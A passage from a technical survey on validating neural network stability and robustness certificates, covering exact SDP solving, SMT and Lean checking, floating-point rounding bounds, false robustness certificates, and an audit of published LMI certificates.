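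An SDP with integer data may have no rational solution. For example, [[1, x], [x, 2]] ⪰ 0 requires x² ≤ 2, and [[2x, 2], [2, x]] ⪰ 0 requires x ≥ √2. Only x = √2 satisfies both. *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs* (Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata, 2025) gives a method that can handle such cases even when the kind of number in the solution isn't known in advance.

The method starts from a numerical solution of the highest possible rank and treats the kernel as a further unknown. In the example, both matrices have rank 1, so each has a kernel vector, which we can write as (y, 1) for the first matrix and (u, 1) for the other. Multiplying out gives four equations:

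y + x = 0, xy + 2 = 0, 2xu + 2 = 0, 2u + x = 0.

Their only solutions have x = √2 or x = −√2. The negative one fails because it makes the diagonal entry 2x negative.

In general, a real solution of these equations is positive semidefinite if it is close enough to an exact solution of the highest rank. The equations make the right number of eigenvalues exactly zero, and the others are too far from zero to change sign. If the equations have a whole family of solutions, the method fixes some entries of X at their numerical values until the right solution is isolated. An algebra program then finds the solutions exactly, as roots of a polynomial with rational coefficients. Kolmogorov and colleagues prove that the equations contain a correct isolated solution if the numerical one is accurate enough. The accuracy required depends on the unknown exact solution, so a user can't check this beforehand.

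The method was tested on 20 degenerate SDPs from the literature with matrices of two to six rows. Each problem came in a clean version, with many zeros in the data, and a version scrambled by a random change of coordinates. The method certified 16 of the 20 in both versions, in at most about eight seconds each. An older, purely algebraic method solved all 20 clean problems in its better variant, but only 11 of the scrambled ones. The four problems that the new method failed to certify had matrices of four, five, six and six rows, and most of those runs reached the ten-minute limit.

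A 100-neuron network needs a matrix with 200 rows, so this approach is far from practical for neural certificates. It is also rarely necessary for these certificates, because irrational solutions can be unavoidable only at the best rate the LMI can certify.

### Checking with logic solvers

SMT solvers can check a certificate by searching for a counterexample in exact arithmetic. Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate (2020) use this check repeatedly in *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers*. A learner proposes a function V, and the SMT solver Z3 searches for a state where V is not positive or where it increases. If Z3 proves that no such state exists, V is a valid Lyapunov function. Otherwise the learner adds the state to its constraints and proposes a new function. Z3 can also represent an irrational root exactly, by storing a polynomial and two fractions with only that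 root between them.

The learner can use ordinary floating-point optimisation, because a bad proposal only adds another round. Ahmed and colleagues compared such a learner with one that uses Z3 itself, and reported that the approach scales to models with ten state variables.

A similar loop would expose the false certificate for the neuron with w = 1 + 10⁻⁹. At the point x = η = 1, zᵀFz equals −2 × 10⁻⁹Λ, so Λ ≤ 0 is required. The point x = 0, η = 1 requires 2Λ ≥ P. These conditions contradict each other under the normalisation P ≥ 1, so an exact learner could conclude that no certificate exists.

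The loop has trouble when only exact coefficients work. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, give the continuous-time system

dx₁/dt = −x₁³ + x₁⁵x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂³ − x₁⁶.

The system's only quadratic Lyapunov functions are the positive multiples of x₁² + x₂². If the coefficient of x₁² is too large by 10⁻⁸, V increases at x₁ = 20,000 and x₂ = 1. A numerical learner is unlikely to find two exactly equal coefficients, and adding counterexamples may never correct the difference. Liu and Fitzsimmons therefore derive such equalities algebraically before the search begins. They also found that using an SMT solver to choose the coefficients directly can be slow with more than three unknowns.

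### Proposals from a language model

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the learner. The model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where necessary, a controller. The program turns the proof into a list of inequalities and sends each one to SMT solvers or to the proof assistant Lean. For Lean, the model also writes the proof and uses error messages to correct failed attempts. As with ValidSDP in Coq, a bad proposal can waste time but can't make Lean accept a false statement.

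In one problem, the goal is to find a controller that keeps a two-variable system out of an unsafe disc. The model proposed the barrier 1 − x₁² − x₂², which trajectories starting near the origin must never cross. SMT solvers proved three of the four inequalities. The last one contains cos x₁, and the only solver that could attempt it ran out of time after 30 seconds. Lean accepted the third proof the model wrote.

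The system found and proved certificates for 81 of 105 problems, about three quarters of which were stability or safety problems. It succeeded on 63 without any feedback. Cao and colleagues then ran each type of checker separately on the 81 certificates, allowing up to 900 seconds per inequality.

| Checker | Polynomial systems proved (41) | Other systems proved (40) | Mean time per proved certificate |
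|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 18 | 3.7 s |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 | 579 s |
| SMT and Lean combined | 41 | 40 | 119 s |

The combined system was certain to pass this test, because the 81 certificates are the ones it had already proved. The other two rows show that the checkers have different strengths. Raising the SMT solvers' time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per inequality added only one certificate, so they usually either succeed quickly or not at all. Lean does better with functions such as sines and cosines.

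Cao and colleagues also ran a method that trains polynomial neural Lyapunov functions and checks them with MOSEK in floating point. It reported success on seven of eight systems, but four of those certificates failed a stricter recheck. The four may still be valid, since Cao and colleagues treat an indecisive numerical result as inconclusive.

### The cost of exactness

For a certificate with a reasonable margin, floating-point validation takes much less computation than any of these methods. Even inside Coq, the Cholesky check for a matrix with 400 rows takes about as long as an average successful SMT proof in the LLM2Cert tests, which used systems with at most about ten state variables. Roux's experiments showed that general SMT solvers also perform poorly on quadratic certificates.

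Exact LDLᵀ factorisation is the better fallback for a neural LMI. It works on the same matrices as the floating-point check, handles zero eigenvalues, and always gives a definite answer. If it finds a negative pivot, these P and Λ are invalid for the stored weights. Running it only on certificates that fail the fast check would keep the extra computation low.

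## From a valid inequality to a network running in finite precision

An exact check can prove F ⪰ 0 for the stored weights, but the theorem behind F concerns the map x⁺ = φ(Wx) over the real numbers. A deployed network computes a slightly different map because the processor rounds nearly every result, engineers often store the weights in fewer bits to save memory, and the program approximates tanh. The certificate therefore does not apply directly to the deployed network, although a slightly weaker conclusion usually holds.

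### Shortened weights

Shortened weights are the easiest of these differences to handle, because the network keeps the same form. One can rebuild F from the new weights Ŵ and the old P and Λ, then repeat the interval check, which takes milliseconds. If Ŵ = W + Δ, F changes only by −ΛΔ and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks. No eigenvalue of F then moves by more than the largest singular value of ΛΔ, so any certificate with a margin larger than this value remains valid.

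Suppose a network has 100 neurons and multipliers of at most 1, and an engineer rounds its weights to multiples of 1/128, which fit in 8 bits. Each weight moves by at most 1/256, so the eigenvalues move by at most 0.39, and typically by about 0.05 if the errors have random signs. If the old P and Λ fail the recheck, the solver can search for new ones using Ŵ.

Sometimes no certificate exists at any rate below 1. Rounding w = 0.97 to the nearest sixteenth gives w = 1, and with a ReLU the state then never shrinks. Storing the neuron with w = 1 − 10⁻⁹, which passed the double-precision check, in single precision also rounds w to 1.

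### How far rounding can push the state

Rounding during execution is harder to handle because the error changes at every step. Let f be the exact map, and measure lengths in the norm that P defines, |v|_P = √(vᵀPv). Suppose the certificate proves that f contracts distances by a factor ρ, and the deployed network computes f(x) plus an error of length at most e. If the exact and rounded runs are a distance d apart at one step, they are at most ρd + e apart at the next. Starting from the same state, their distance after k steps is therefore at most

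e(1 + ρ + … + ρᵏ⁻¹) < e/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9 and e = 10⁻⁷, the rounded run stays within 10⁻⁶ of the exact one. The exact run converges to the rest point, so the rounded run approaches a ball of radius 10⁻⁶ around that point. Two rounded runs can end up 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, since each has its own rounding errors.

A single ReLU neuron with w = 0.9 can come close to this bound on a processor that rounds each new state to the nearest multiple of a fixed step h. The rounding error is at most h/2, so the bound is 5h. A state of 4h maps to 3.6h, which rounds back to 4h, so the state stays at 4h.

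In floating point, the gaps between representable numbers shrink along with the state. For a network without biases, the error is at most a small multiple of |x|_P, which raises the rate ρ only slightly. The state of the single-precision neuron keeps shrinking until it reaches a few multiples of the smallest positive representable number, about 10⁻⁴⁵. With biases, the rest point is usually not zero, so the errors near it stay roughly constant in size.

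The ball grows quickly as ρ approaches 1. For e = 10⁻⁷, its radius is 10⁻⁵ at ρ = 0.99, 10⁻⁴ at ρ = 0.999 and 0.1 at ρ = 0.999999. At ρ = 1 the errors can add up without limit, and a controller that updates every 10 milliseconds could drift by 0.86 in a day. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) describes this limiting case for recurrent networks that must remember a symbolic state. If a cycle of inputs should return the network exactly to its earlier state, the ideal map preserves any existing error, and new errors add to it. The errors in that paper come from imperfect training, but rounding errors add up in the same way.

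Contraction also makes the bound independent of the number of steps. *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) uses it to prove that a finite recurrent network can follow certain random systems to any chosen accuracy at all times. Running a contracting network backwards makes errors grow instead. In *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026), reconstructing the earlier states of a dissipative network multiplied the error by 1.42 per step. The relative error in the derivatives computed from those states passed 10⁻³ after 44 steps in single precision and after 101 in double precision, which is about 500 million times finer.

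A rounded network has finitely many possible states, so with a constant input every run eventually repeats. It may settle on a single state or on a cycle that has no counterpart in the exact network. *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) had to exclude runs of simple iterated maps that rounding had trapped in this way. The bound allows such cycles, but only inside the ball.

### The size of the error in one step

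Using the bound requires a proven value of e. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a standard error model that can supply most of it. If u is the largest relative error of one operation (ε in Rump's theorem), the total error in a sum of n products is at most γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for underflow.

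Consider a tanh network with 100 neurons, ρ = 0.9 and P = I, in which the absolute weights into each neuron sum to 2. Every state entry lies between −1 and 1, so the error in each neuron's input is at most 2γ₁₀₀. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so it does not enlarge this error, and the error vector over all 100 neurons has length at most √100 · 2γ₁₀₀ = 20γ₁₀₀. The figures below leave out biases and the error in evaluating tanh.

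| Format | u | γ₁₀₀ | e | e/(1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Single precision | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Double precision | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹² |

The half-precision bound is useless because the state vector is never longer than 10 anyway. Real errors partly cancel and are usually much smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. Many accelerators multiply in half precision and add in single precision, which would reduce the error considerably, but Murray leaves that case to future work.

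If P is not the identity, converting to the P-norm and back multiplies the bound by up to the square root of the ratio between P's largest and smallest eigenvalues. A ratio of 10,000 would raise the single-precision bound to 0.12. A certificate with a well-conditioned P can therefore be more useful than one with a slightly better rate.

The P-norm can still be worth using despite this drawback. Murray bounds the deviation in a feed-forward network layer by layer, using a recursion like ρd + e but with roughly the layer's largest singular value in place of ρ. For a recurrent network with W = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]], that factor is about 10 at every step, so the bound grows without limit. With P = Λ = diag(1, 10,000), the same network contracts at ρ = 0.6, and the bound stays finite.

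None of this holds if a number overflows. Many fixed-point processors use wrapping arithmetic, in which a sum just above the largest value becomes the most negative one, so a single error can be as large as the whole range. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) uses a Lyapunov function to limit how much the hidden state can grow from layer to layer, which helps to prevent overflow. For floating point, Murray uses the deviation bound for one layer to help prove that the next layer cannot overflow, and then uses that proof to justify the next layer's deviation bound.

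### An approximate tanh

Murray's theory covers only activations that a computer evaluates without rounding, such as the ReLU, so it excludes tanh. The LMI has a similar problem with tanh, because the exact function has slopes between 0 and 1 but a computed version may not.

Small processors sometimes read tanh from a table. Suppose the table has entries at multiples of 1/16 and the program uses the nearest one. An input just above 1/32 then gives tanh(1/16) ≈ 0.062, about twice the input. Two inputs on opposite sides of 1/32 give different outputs however close they are. No multiplier based on the slope limits is valid for this function.

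The remedy is to keep the exact tanh in the LMI and count the table's error as part of e. For the neuron with w = 0.9, that error is at most 1/32, so the state should end up within 0.31 of zero. Starting from x = 1, the state reaches about 0.245 after seven steps and stays there, whereas the exact network converges to zero. A finer table or interpolation between entries would shrink this ball around zero.

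The same reasoning applies to errors much larger than rounding. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step with a neural network that imitates it. The original controller is designed to tolerate errors up to a chosen size, so the stability guarantee still holds if the network's approximation error stays within that limit.

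### Rounding in control programs

Roux treats rounding in the analysis and rounding in the analysed program as separate problems. To handle rounding in the program, he finds an invariant for an ideal version of the program that computes with real numbers. He then bounds the program's rounding errors and checks that the invariant still holds with errors of that size. Coq has checked the theory behind this step.

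His programs also read a sensor at every pass, and rounding can be treated as a small addition to the sensor's effect. If the input can move the state by at most b in the P-norm, a state inside the ellipsoid |x|_P ≤ R stays inside as long as

ρR + b + e ≤ R.

In one of Roux's examples, a regulator with three state variables, the sensor can change the first variable by up to 0.0237 per pass. The variables stay below about 0.5, so a double-precision rounding error is around 10⁻¹⁶, roughly a hundred trillion times smaller. Roux finds that rounding errors usually fit easily within the invariant's slack. A neural controller that runs in single precision and adds hundreds of products in each sum has a much smaller margin for rounding error.

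### False certificates for classifiers

The best measurements of this gap come from image classifiers rather than stability problems. Lipschitz-based certifiers prove that a classification is robust to every input change smaller than a radius ε by comparing the winning class's lead over each other class with Lε, where L bounds how fast that lead can change.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier that does this in exact rational arithmetic, and proves the program correct. But the proof assumes that the network also computes with real numbers. L is usually an overestimate, so the slack might absorb the network's rounding errors.

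Murray moved test images to points very close to a decision boundary and found 30 false certificates for each of three single-precision networks. The radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision, they rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. At the radii used in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for these networks.

He then deliberately added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, and cancelled its effect with biases in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and L does not depend on the biases. In single precision, cancelling such large numbers leaves large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image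 within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

A stability certificate has the same weakness, because F does not contain the biases either. The neuron x⁺ = ReLU(0.9x + b) has the same P, Λ and ρ for every b. With b = 0.1, it settles near 1, and in single precision the ball has a radius of about 10⁻⁶. With b = 100,000, it settles near one million, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, and the radius is about 0.6. That error remains even if a later layer subtracts the million.

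A larger L can't fix the problem, because a rounded network is not a Lipschitz function. In single precision, 1 + x rounds to 1 when x = 2⁻²⁴, and to 1 + 2⁻²³ when x is the next larger number. The two inputs differ by 2⁻⁴⁷, so the outputs are about 17 million times further apart than the inputs. For the same reason, two rounded runs of a contracting network may stop getting closer once they are very near each other.

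Murray therefore keeps the exact network's L and bounds the rounding separately. The winning class's computed lead must exceed Lε plus two deviation bounds, one for the original input and one that covers every other input within the radius. The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. Murray proved the theory in Rocq (formerly Coq), but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

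Some inputs lose their certificates because of the extra terms. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision. The percentages in the last column are based on tighter deviation bounds, obtained from a double-precision run of the same network.

| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
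| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but lost only 1.16 percentage points, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the difference to the inputs. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 images and 35 times for EMNIST. No certificates were lost in double precision, and all were lost in half precision.

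### Verifiers with rounding errors of their own

Rounding can also make the verifier wrong, much as it can an unvalidated LMI check. Tobler and colleagues tested an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and others on a network with one input and two output weights of about ±1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest magnitude that single precision stores with full accuracy. The certifier computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified every output as robust at every radius, even though the answer changes when the input changes sign. The likely cause is underflow, because the square of such a weight is too small for single precision and rounds to zero.

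A separate programming error in the same certifier had more practical consequences. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length, which made the computed Lipschitz constant too small when the weights were small. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves a ReLU network's output essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

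The verified certifier's exact arithmetic prevents the first failure, and the proof that its code is correct rules out programming errors like the second. But exact arithmetic is slow, and the certifier needed 19 hours to compute the Lipschitz bounds for its CIFAR-10 network. Murray later did the main calculation in double precision with a proven error bound. This took 19.5 seconds and gave almost identical results.

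More general verifiers can fail too. Tsao and Talbot tested several on nine small ReLU problems in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper. In each problem, the verifier must determine whether any permitted input makes the network's output violate a condition. They switched off the quick counterexample searches that most of these tools run first. Two leading verifiers, αβ-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT, then reported that two of the networks were safe although counterexamples exist.

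Tsao and Talbot blame floating-point errors for the wrong answers. This is plausible for PyRAT, whose GPU version cannot control the direction of rounding, but they did not trace the wrong answers to particular rounding errors. αβ-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in a competition, where it combined a mixed-integer programming solver with searches for counterexamples. Its wrong answers came when it ran its default algorithm, which splits the problem into smaller cases, without those searches. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding on a GPU. It gave no wrong answers but settled only two of the nine problems within five minutes. The CPU version of PyRAT, which also rounds outward, settled one.

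Checking a finished proof is easier than making the whole verifier sound. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a formally verified checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). It uses exact arithmetic and took on average between four and five times as long as the original verification and checking. This checker and JET both model the network with real numbers, so their results apply to a deployed network only with a separate bound on its rounding errors.

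## Would published neural stability certificates survive validation?

Most published certificates would probably survive validation after a small change to the claim. But nobody seems to have published a systematic audit, so there is no known failure rate. The closest evidence is in *LLM2Cert*, which rechecked seven polynomial neural Lyapunov functions that a MOSEK-based method had accepted. Four failed the stricter check, but seven certificates from one method can't represent the whole field. The remaining evidence is in individual papers, few of which report enough for an outsider to check their certificates.

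### What the papers report

Four papers from 2024 to 2026 cover the main kinds of LMI certificate for neural networks. Three have already come up: La Bella and colleagues on recurrent networks, Hamelbeck and Schiffer on Lipschitz bounds, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui on implicit controllers. The fourth, Zhang and Xu's *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, certifies neural controllers for plants whose matrix entries are known only to within an interval. The certificate is an ellipsoid of starting states from which the system comes to rest for any entries within those intervals.

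| | Calafiore and El Ghaoui | Hamelbeck and Schiffer | Zhang and Xu | La Bella and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | None (direct search over two numbers) | Not named | MOSEK | MOSEK |
| Solver tolerance | Not applicable | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Main inequality | Non-strict | Non-strict | Strict | Strict |
| What fixes the scale | The running cost | The output weights | Limits on the first layer's inputs | Limits on the region; a lower bound on the multiplier variable in one step |
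| Quantity optimised | Cost bound | Squared Lipschitz bound | Size of the ellipsoid | Size of the ellipsoid, controller performance |
| Reported margin | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | None | None | None |
| Check afterwards | Eigenvalues of the rounded matrix | Search for bad inputs | Simulated runs | Simulated runs |
| Weights printed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Certificate printed | Yes, to four decimals | No | No | No |

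Only the first certificate can be checked from the paper alone. The strict inequalities in two of the papers give no protection by themselves, because solvers treat them as non-strict. La Bella and colleagues cite a sector bound verified in the proof assistant Coq, which covers part of the reasoning about activation functions, but they report no comparable check of the matrices MOSEK computed.

Xu and Sivaranjani, whose method retests the inequality at every layer, have published their code and a Python package, so readers can regenerate a certificate instead of copying it from the page. The code also helps to settle doubts about formulas. The matrix inequality in their paper uses αβ and (α + β)/2, where α and β are the activation's slope limits. For a leaky ReLU with slopes of 0.5 and 1, these are 0.5 and 0.75, but the paper's leaky ReLU formulas give 0.75 and 0.625.

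This is probably a misprint. But if a program used the printed values, the slope inequality the proof relies on would be false for this activation. A validated eigenvalue check could still pass, because it tests only the matrix it is given. Anyone checking a certificate therefore has to rebuild the matrix from the theorem.

### One certificate checked exactly

Calafiore and El Ghaoui's certificate, with P = 1.3006 and both multipliers equal to 0.7749, is small enough to check by hand. Its claimed upper bound on the running cost from a starting state x₀ is 1.3006x₀². Every number in the problem is a short decimal, so exact arithmetic is easy.

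The matrix has three rows, for the plant's state x and the controller's two hidden units, η₁ and η₂. The hidden units mirror each other, so replacing them with their sum and difference splits the matrix in two. With the sign reversed, so that the result has to be positive definite, the part for x and η₁ − η₂ is

[[0.01499328, −0.01420608], [−0.01420608, 0.01349138]].

Its determinant is about 4.67 × 10⁻⁷, and its diagonal entries are positive. The part for η₁ + η₂ is the single number 0.2905875. The certificate is therefore exactly valid for the printed plant and weights.

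The certificate has very little margin in P. The smallest valid P is about 1.30056, which ordinary rounding happened to move up to 1.3006. No multiplier works at P = 1.3005, one unit lower in the last digit. If the smallest valid P had been 1.30054, the same rule would have rounded it down to 1.3005 and made the certificate invalid. The multipliers have more margin, since any common value between about 0.7736 and 0.7763 is valid at P = 1.3006.

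This method can't prove the cost bound of 1.3005x₀², but the bound is true even if the certificate at P = 1.3005 is invalid. Calafiore and El Ghaoui also calculate this controller's true cost, which is lower, at 1.0744x₀².

The same distinction applies to stability. If P and Λ fail a check, another pair may prove the same rate, or the same pair may prove a slightly slower one. Even if no pair works at any rate below 1, this shows only that the method can't certify stability for the whole class of activation functions with these slopes. Showing that a network is unstable requires a run that fails to settle, such as that of the ReLU neuron with w = 1 + 10⁻⁹, whose state keeps growing.

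### The effect of printing four decimals

Rounding a matrix to four decimals changes each entry by up to 5 × 10⁻⁵. By the padding rule, this can move the eigenvalues of an s×s matrix by up to s times that amount, which is 0.005 for the matrix P of a 100-neuron network. Rounding errors with random signs would typically move the extreme eigenvalues of this P by about 0.0006.

P appears in two separate diagonal blocks of the stability matrix F, so its error doesn't double. Rounding Λ adds at most another 0.00015 if W doesn't stretch any vector. A margin of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would cover solver errors at this size, but the worst-case rounding error in the printed matrices would be about 2,500 times that margin, and the typical error nearly 300 times. The printed certificate could therefore be invalid even if the stored one is valid.

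A failed check of printed matrices is therefore weak evidence against the matrices on the author's computer. The effect of rounding also depends on scale. Four decimal places are plenty if the entries of P are around 10,000, but nearly useless if they are around 0.001. For the earlier neuron with w = 0.9 and Λ = ρ = 1, the smallest valid P is 0.56411…, which becomes invalid when rounded to 0.5641.

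Printing rounded weights causes a separate problem, because it gives the reader a different network. The certificate may be valid for only one of the two networks. Seventeen significant digits are enough to recover any double-precision number exactly, and providing a data file avoids the problem.

### What simulations can detect

Hamelbeck and Schiffer compared their RNN-SDP bounds with the largest amplification they could find by searching for bad inputs. The average bound was less than 1% above the search result for one step and about 30% above it for long sequences of up to 100 steps.

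The search result is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, so a certified value below it must be wrong. But if the correct certified value is 30% above the search result, an error would have to lower it by about 23% before the comparison revealed a problem. Even at one step, the comparison detects only errors approaching 1%. A relative error of 10⁻⁸ in the solver's squared bound changes the Lipschitz bound by a relative 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is about two million times too small to detect. With an error of 10⁻⁴, SCS's default tolerance, the change would still be about 200 times too small.

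The comparison is good at finding larger mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a missing layer, though how good depends on the search. Hamelbeck and Schiffer tried ten million random pairs of inputs and ran gradient ascent from five starting points. Random sampling consistently found smaller amplifications than gradient ascent, and the gap grew as the sequences got longer. The published curves are averages over 100 networks, which could hide one bad result.

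Hamelbeck and Schiffer take the small gap as a sign of reliability. It is strong evidence that the bounds are tight, but a slightly invalid bound would give an equally small gap. The gap also doesn't guarantee that a slightly low bound would still be valid, since the true constant could be anywhere between the two values. For the single recurrent neuron with weight 0.9, the best possible SDP bound equals the true constant, so any value below it is invalid.

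Zhang and Xu simulated runs from random points on the edge of their ellipsoids, and every run converged. They also ran a more sensitive check, perhaps without intending to, by solving three different LMIs that they had proved must give ellipsoids of the same size. For a chain of four carts joined by springs, with eight state variables, all three gave a volume of 22,473.

Unless the three runs share an error, their agreement makes it unlikely that the volume is wrong by much more than 1 part in 40,000. This is much better evidence than a plot of simulated runs, though this bound is still a couple of thousand times coarser than MOSEK's default tolerance. A validated Cholesky check would prove the result with less work than solving the problem three times.

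### Which certificates are likely to pass

The safest certificates are for a fixed rate with a clear margin, which for 100 neurons means a margin above about 10⁻¹¹. Rounding caused no failures in Roux's controller checks, and VSDP succeeded with the SDPLIB matrix inequalities. Both results suggest that such certificates would pass validation. But none of the four papers in the table reports one, because each optimises something.

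**Optimised certificates** are more likely to fail as published, because they lie so close to the boundary, but they are usually easy to repair. One repair is to blend the optimal answer with a safer one. Suppose the solver's answer violates the inequalities by at most e, and a second solution, found without an objective, satisfies them all with margin m. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a mixture with a fraction t of the second solution has a margin of at least

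tm − (1 − t)e.

If e = 10⁻⁸ and m = 10⁻³, then t = 2 × 10⁻⁵ is enough. If the second solution's objective value is twice the optimum, the mixture is 0.002% worse than the optimum. This should work for Zhang and Xu's ellipsoids if a solution with a reasonable margin exists. For Lipschitz bounds, the repair formulas described earlier also turn a small violation directly into a slightly larger bound.

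La Bella and colleagues used two methods for their design problems. With one, the solver ran into numerical problems on networks of more than three states. The other found solutions in all their tests, which went up to 50 states. The first method's three-state certificate may be sound, but it needs checking more than any other in the table because three states is just below the sizes that caused the solver trouble.

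Designing a controller also adds a rounding step. The solver returns matrices J and S, and the controller's gain is K = JS⁻¹. Once a computer has rounded K, KS no longer equals J exactly. If S is badly conditioned, the difference may be much larger than the solver's own residual. The check therefore has to start from the K that the controller uses and recompute J as KS.

Training controllers to satisfy a stability certificate could make thin margins more common. Calafiore and El Ghaoui suggest adding a penalty proportional to max{0, ν}, where ν is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that must have no positive eigenvalues. The penalty disappears once ν reaches zero, so if the controller's performance improves as ν increases, training will tend to stop at that limit. Using max{0, ν + ε} instead, with ε > 0, would keep ν some distance below zero.

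SOS certificates and degenerate problems carry a real risk of failure. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) describes a ReLU network exactly, using the same polynomial conditions on each neuron as the robustness problems that Ueda and colleagues studied. The method then searches for a function V that decreases at every step, using variables for the state, neurons and control input at both the current and next steps.

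These problems grow quickly. A problem with two state variables, one control input and ten neurons has 26 variables. If the SOS polynomial uses every monomial up to degree two, its matrix has 378 rows and may have to reproduce 27,405 coefficients. With coefficient errors of 10⁻⁸, the padding rule requires a margin of about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The rest point can remove that margin completely. At rest, every variable keeps its value, so V doesn't change and the SOS polynomial that proves its decrease must be zero. If the polynomial's monomials include the constant 1, the matrix has a zero eigenvalue in every solution, and the problem is not strictly feasible. Users can remove this defect by measuring every variable from its value at rest and dropping the constant monomial. Other defects may remain, and the vanishing margins in deep SDP relaxations suggest that they are not rare.

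Detailleur and colleagues also give an example in which checking the SDP's solution is not enough. The system x⁺ = 2x is obviously unstable, since every nonzero state doubles at each step. For states between −1/2 and 1/2, however, the function

V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5

satisfies their local decrease condition exactly. V has a local maximum at zero, so it decreases as the state runs away. A validated check of that SDP would pass, because the solution really is valid.

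The missing premise is that, for some level γ > V(0), all states with V(x) ≤ γ are inside the interval. The method must also find such a level. Here, the states with V(x) ≤ γ include x = 2 and x = −2 for every γ ≥ 0, and both are outside the interval, so this second step correctly rejects V. A later paper, *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), optimises the estimated region directly. This produces more useful regions but, as with other objectives, tends to push solutions towards the boundary.

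### The model-error objection

An engineer might reply that a residual of 10⁻⁸ is irrelevant because the model of the machine is much less accurate than that, and published examples support this. Zhang and Xu's pendulum is 50 centimetres long, give or take one centimetre. The effect of the motor's torque depends on the square of the length, so it is uncertain by about 4%, which is four million times 10⁻⁸. La Bella and colleagues fitted a recurrent network to data from a simulated chemical process. Their chosen network had a fit of 73%, so a proof about it does not transfer to the process, even if the arithmetic is exact.

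This is a good reason to avoid hours of exact arithmetic when certifying a degenerate model of a machine whose parameters are known to two digits, but it doesn't justify skipping a check that takes milliseconds. If changes of 10⁻⁸ in the matrix can invalidate a certificate, there is no reason to expect it to hold under an error of 4% in the plant. An engineer who takes model error seriously needs a larger margin, and certificates with larger margins pass the check easily.

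Zhang and Xu's approach is the right response to model error. Their certificate covers every pendulum between 49 and 51 centimetres long, though the certified region shrinks as the uncertainty grows. But MOSEK still computes the matrices numerically, and the theorem requires the inequalities to hold exactly. Covering a range of lengths probably leaves some slack at 50 centimetres, though not necessarily in the direction of the solver's error.

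A conclusion can also be badly wrong when the residual is small. In Roux's false loop invariant, all the reported errors were below 10⁻⁸, yet the program left the supposedly safe set within three steps. An engineer can't tell whether 10⁻⁸ is harmless compared with 4% without knowing how much the problem magnifies each.

Some certificates involve no model error. A Lipschitz bound for a trained network concerns the network itself, whose exact weights are stored in a file. Uncertainty about physical quantities therefore can't justify accepting an invalid proof, though the rounding errors of the deployed program still need a separate bound.

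### Methods that compute bounds from the start

Other methods build bounds into the search for a certificate. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains a controller together with a matrix M(x) that defines how distance is measured at each state. Contraction then requires a matrix inequality to hold at every state in a region. Testing sample points would leave the states between them unchecked, so the method computes an interval for each matrix entry that contains its values over the whole region.

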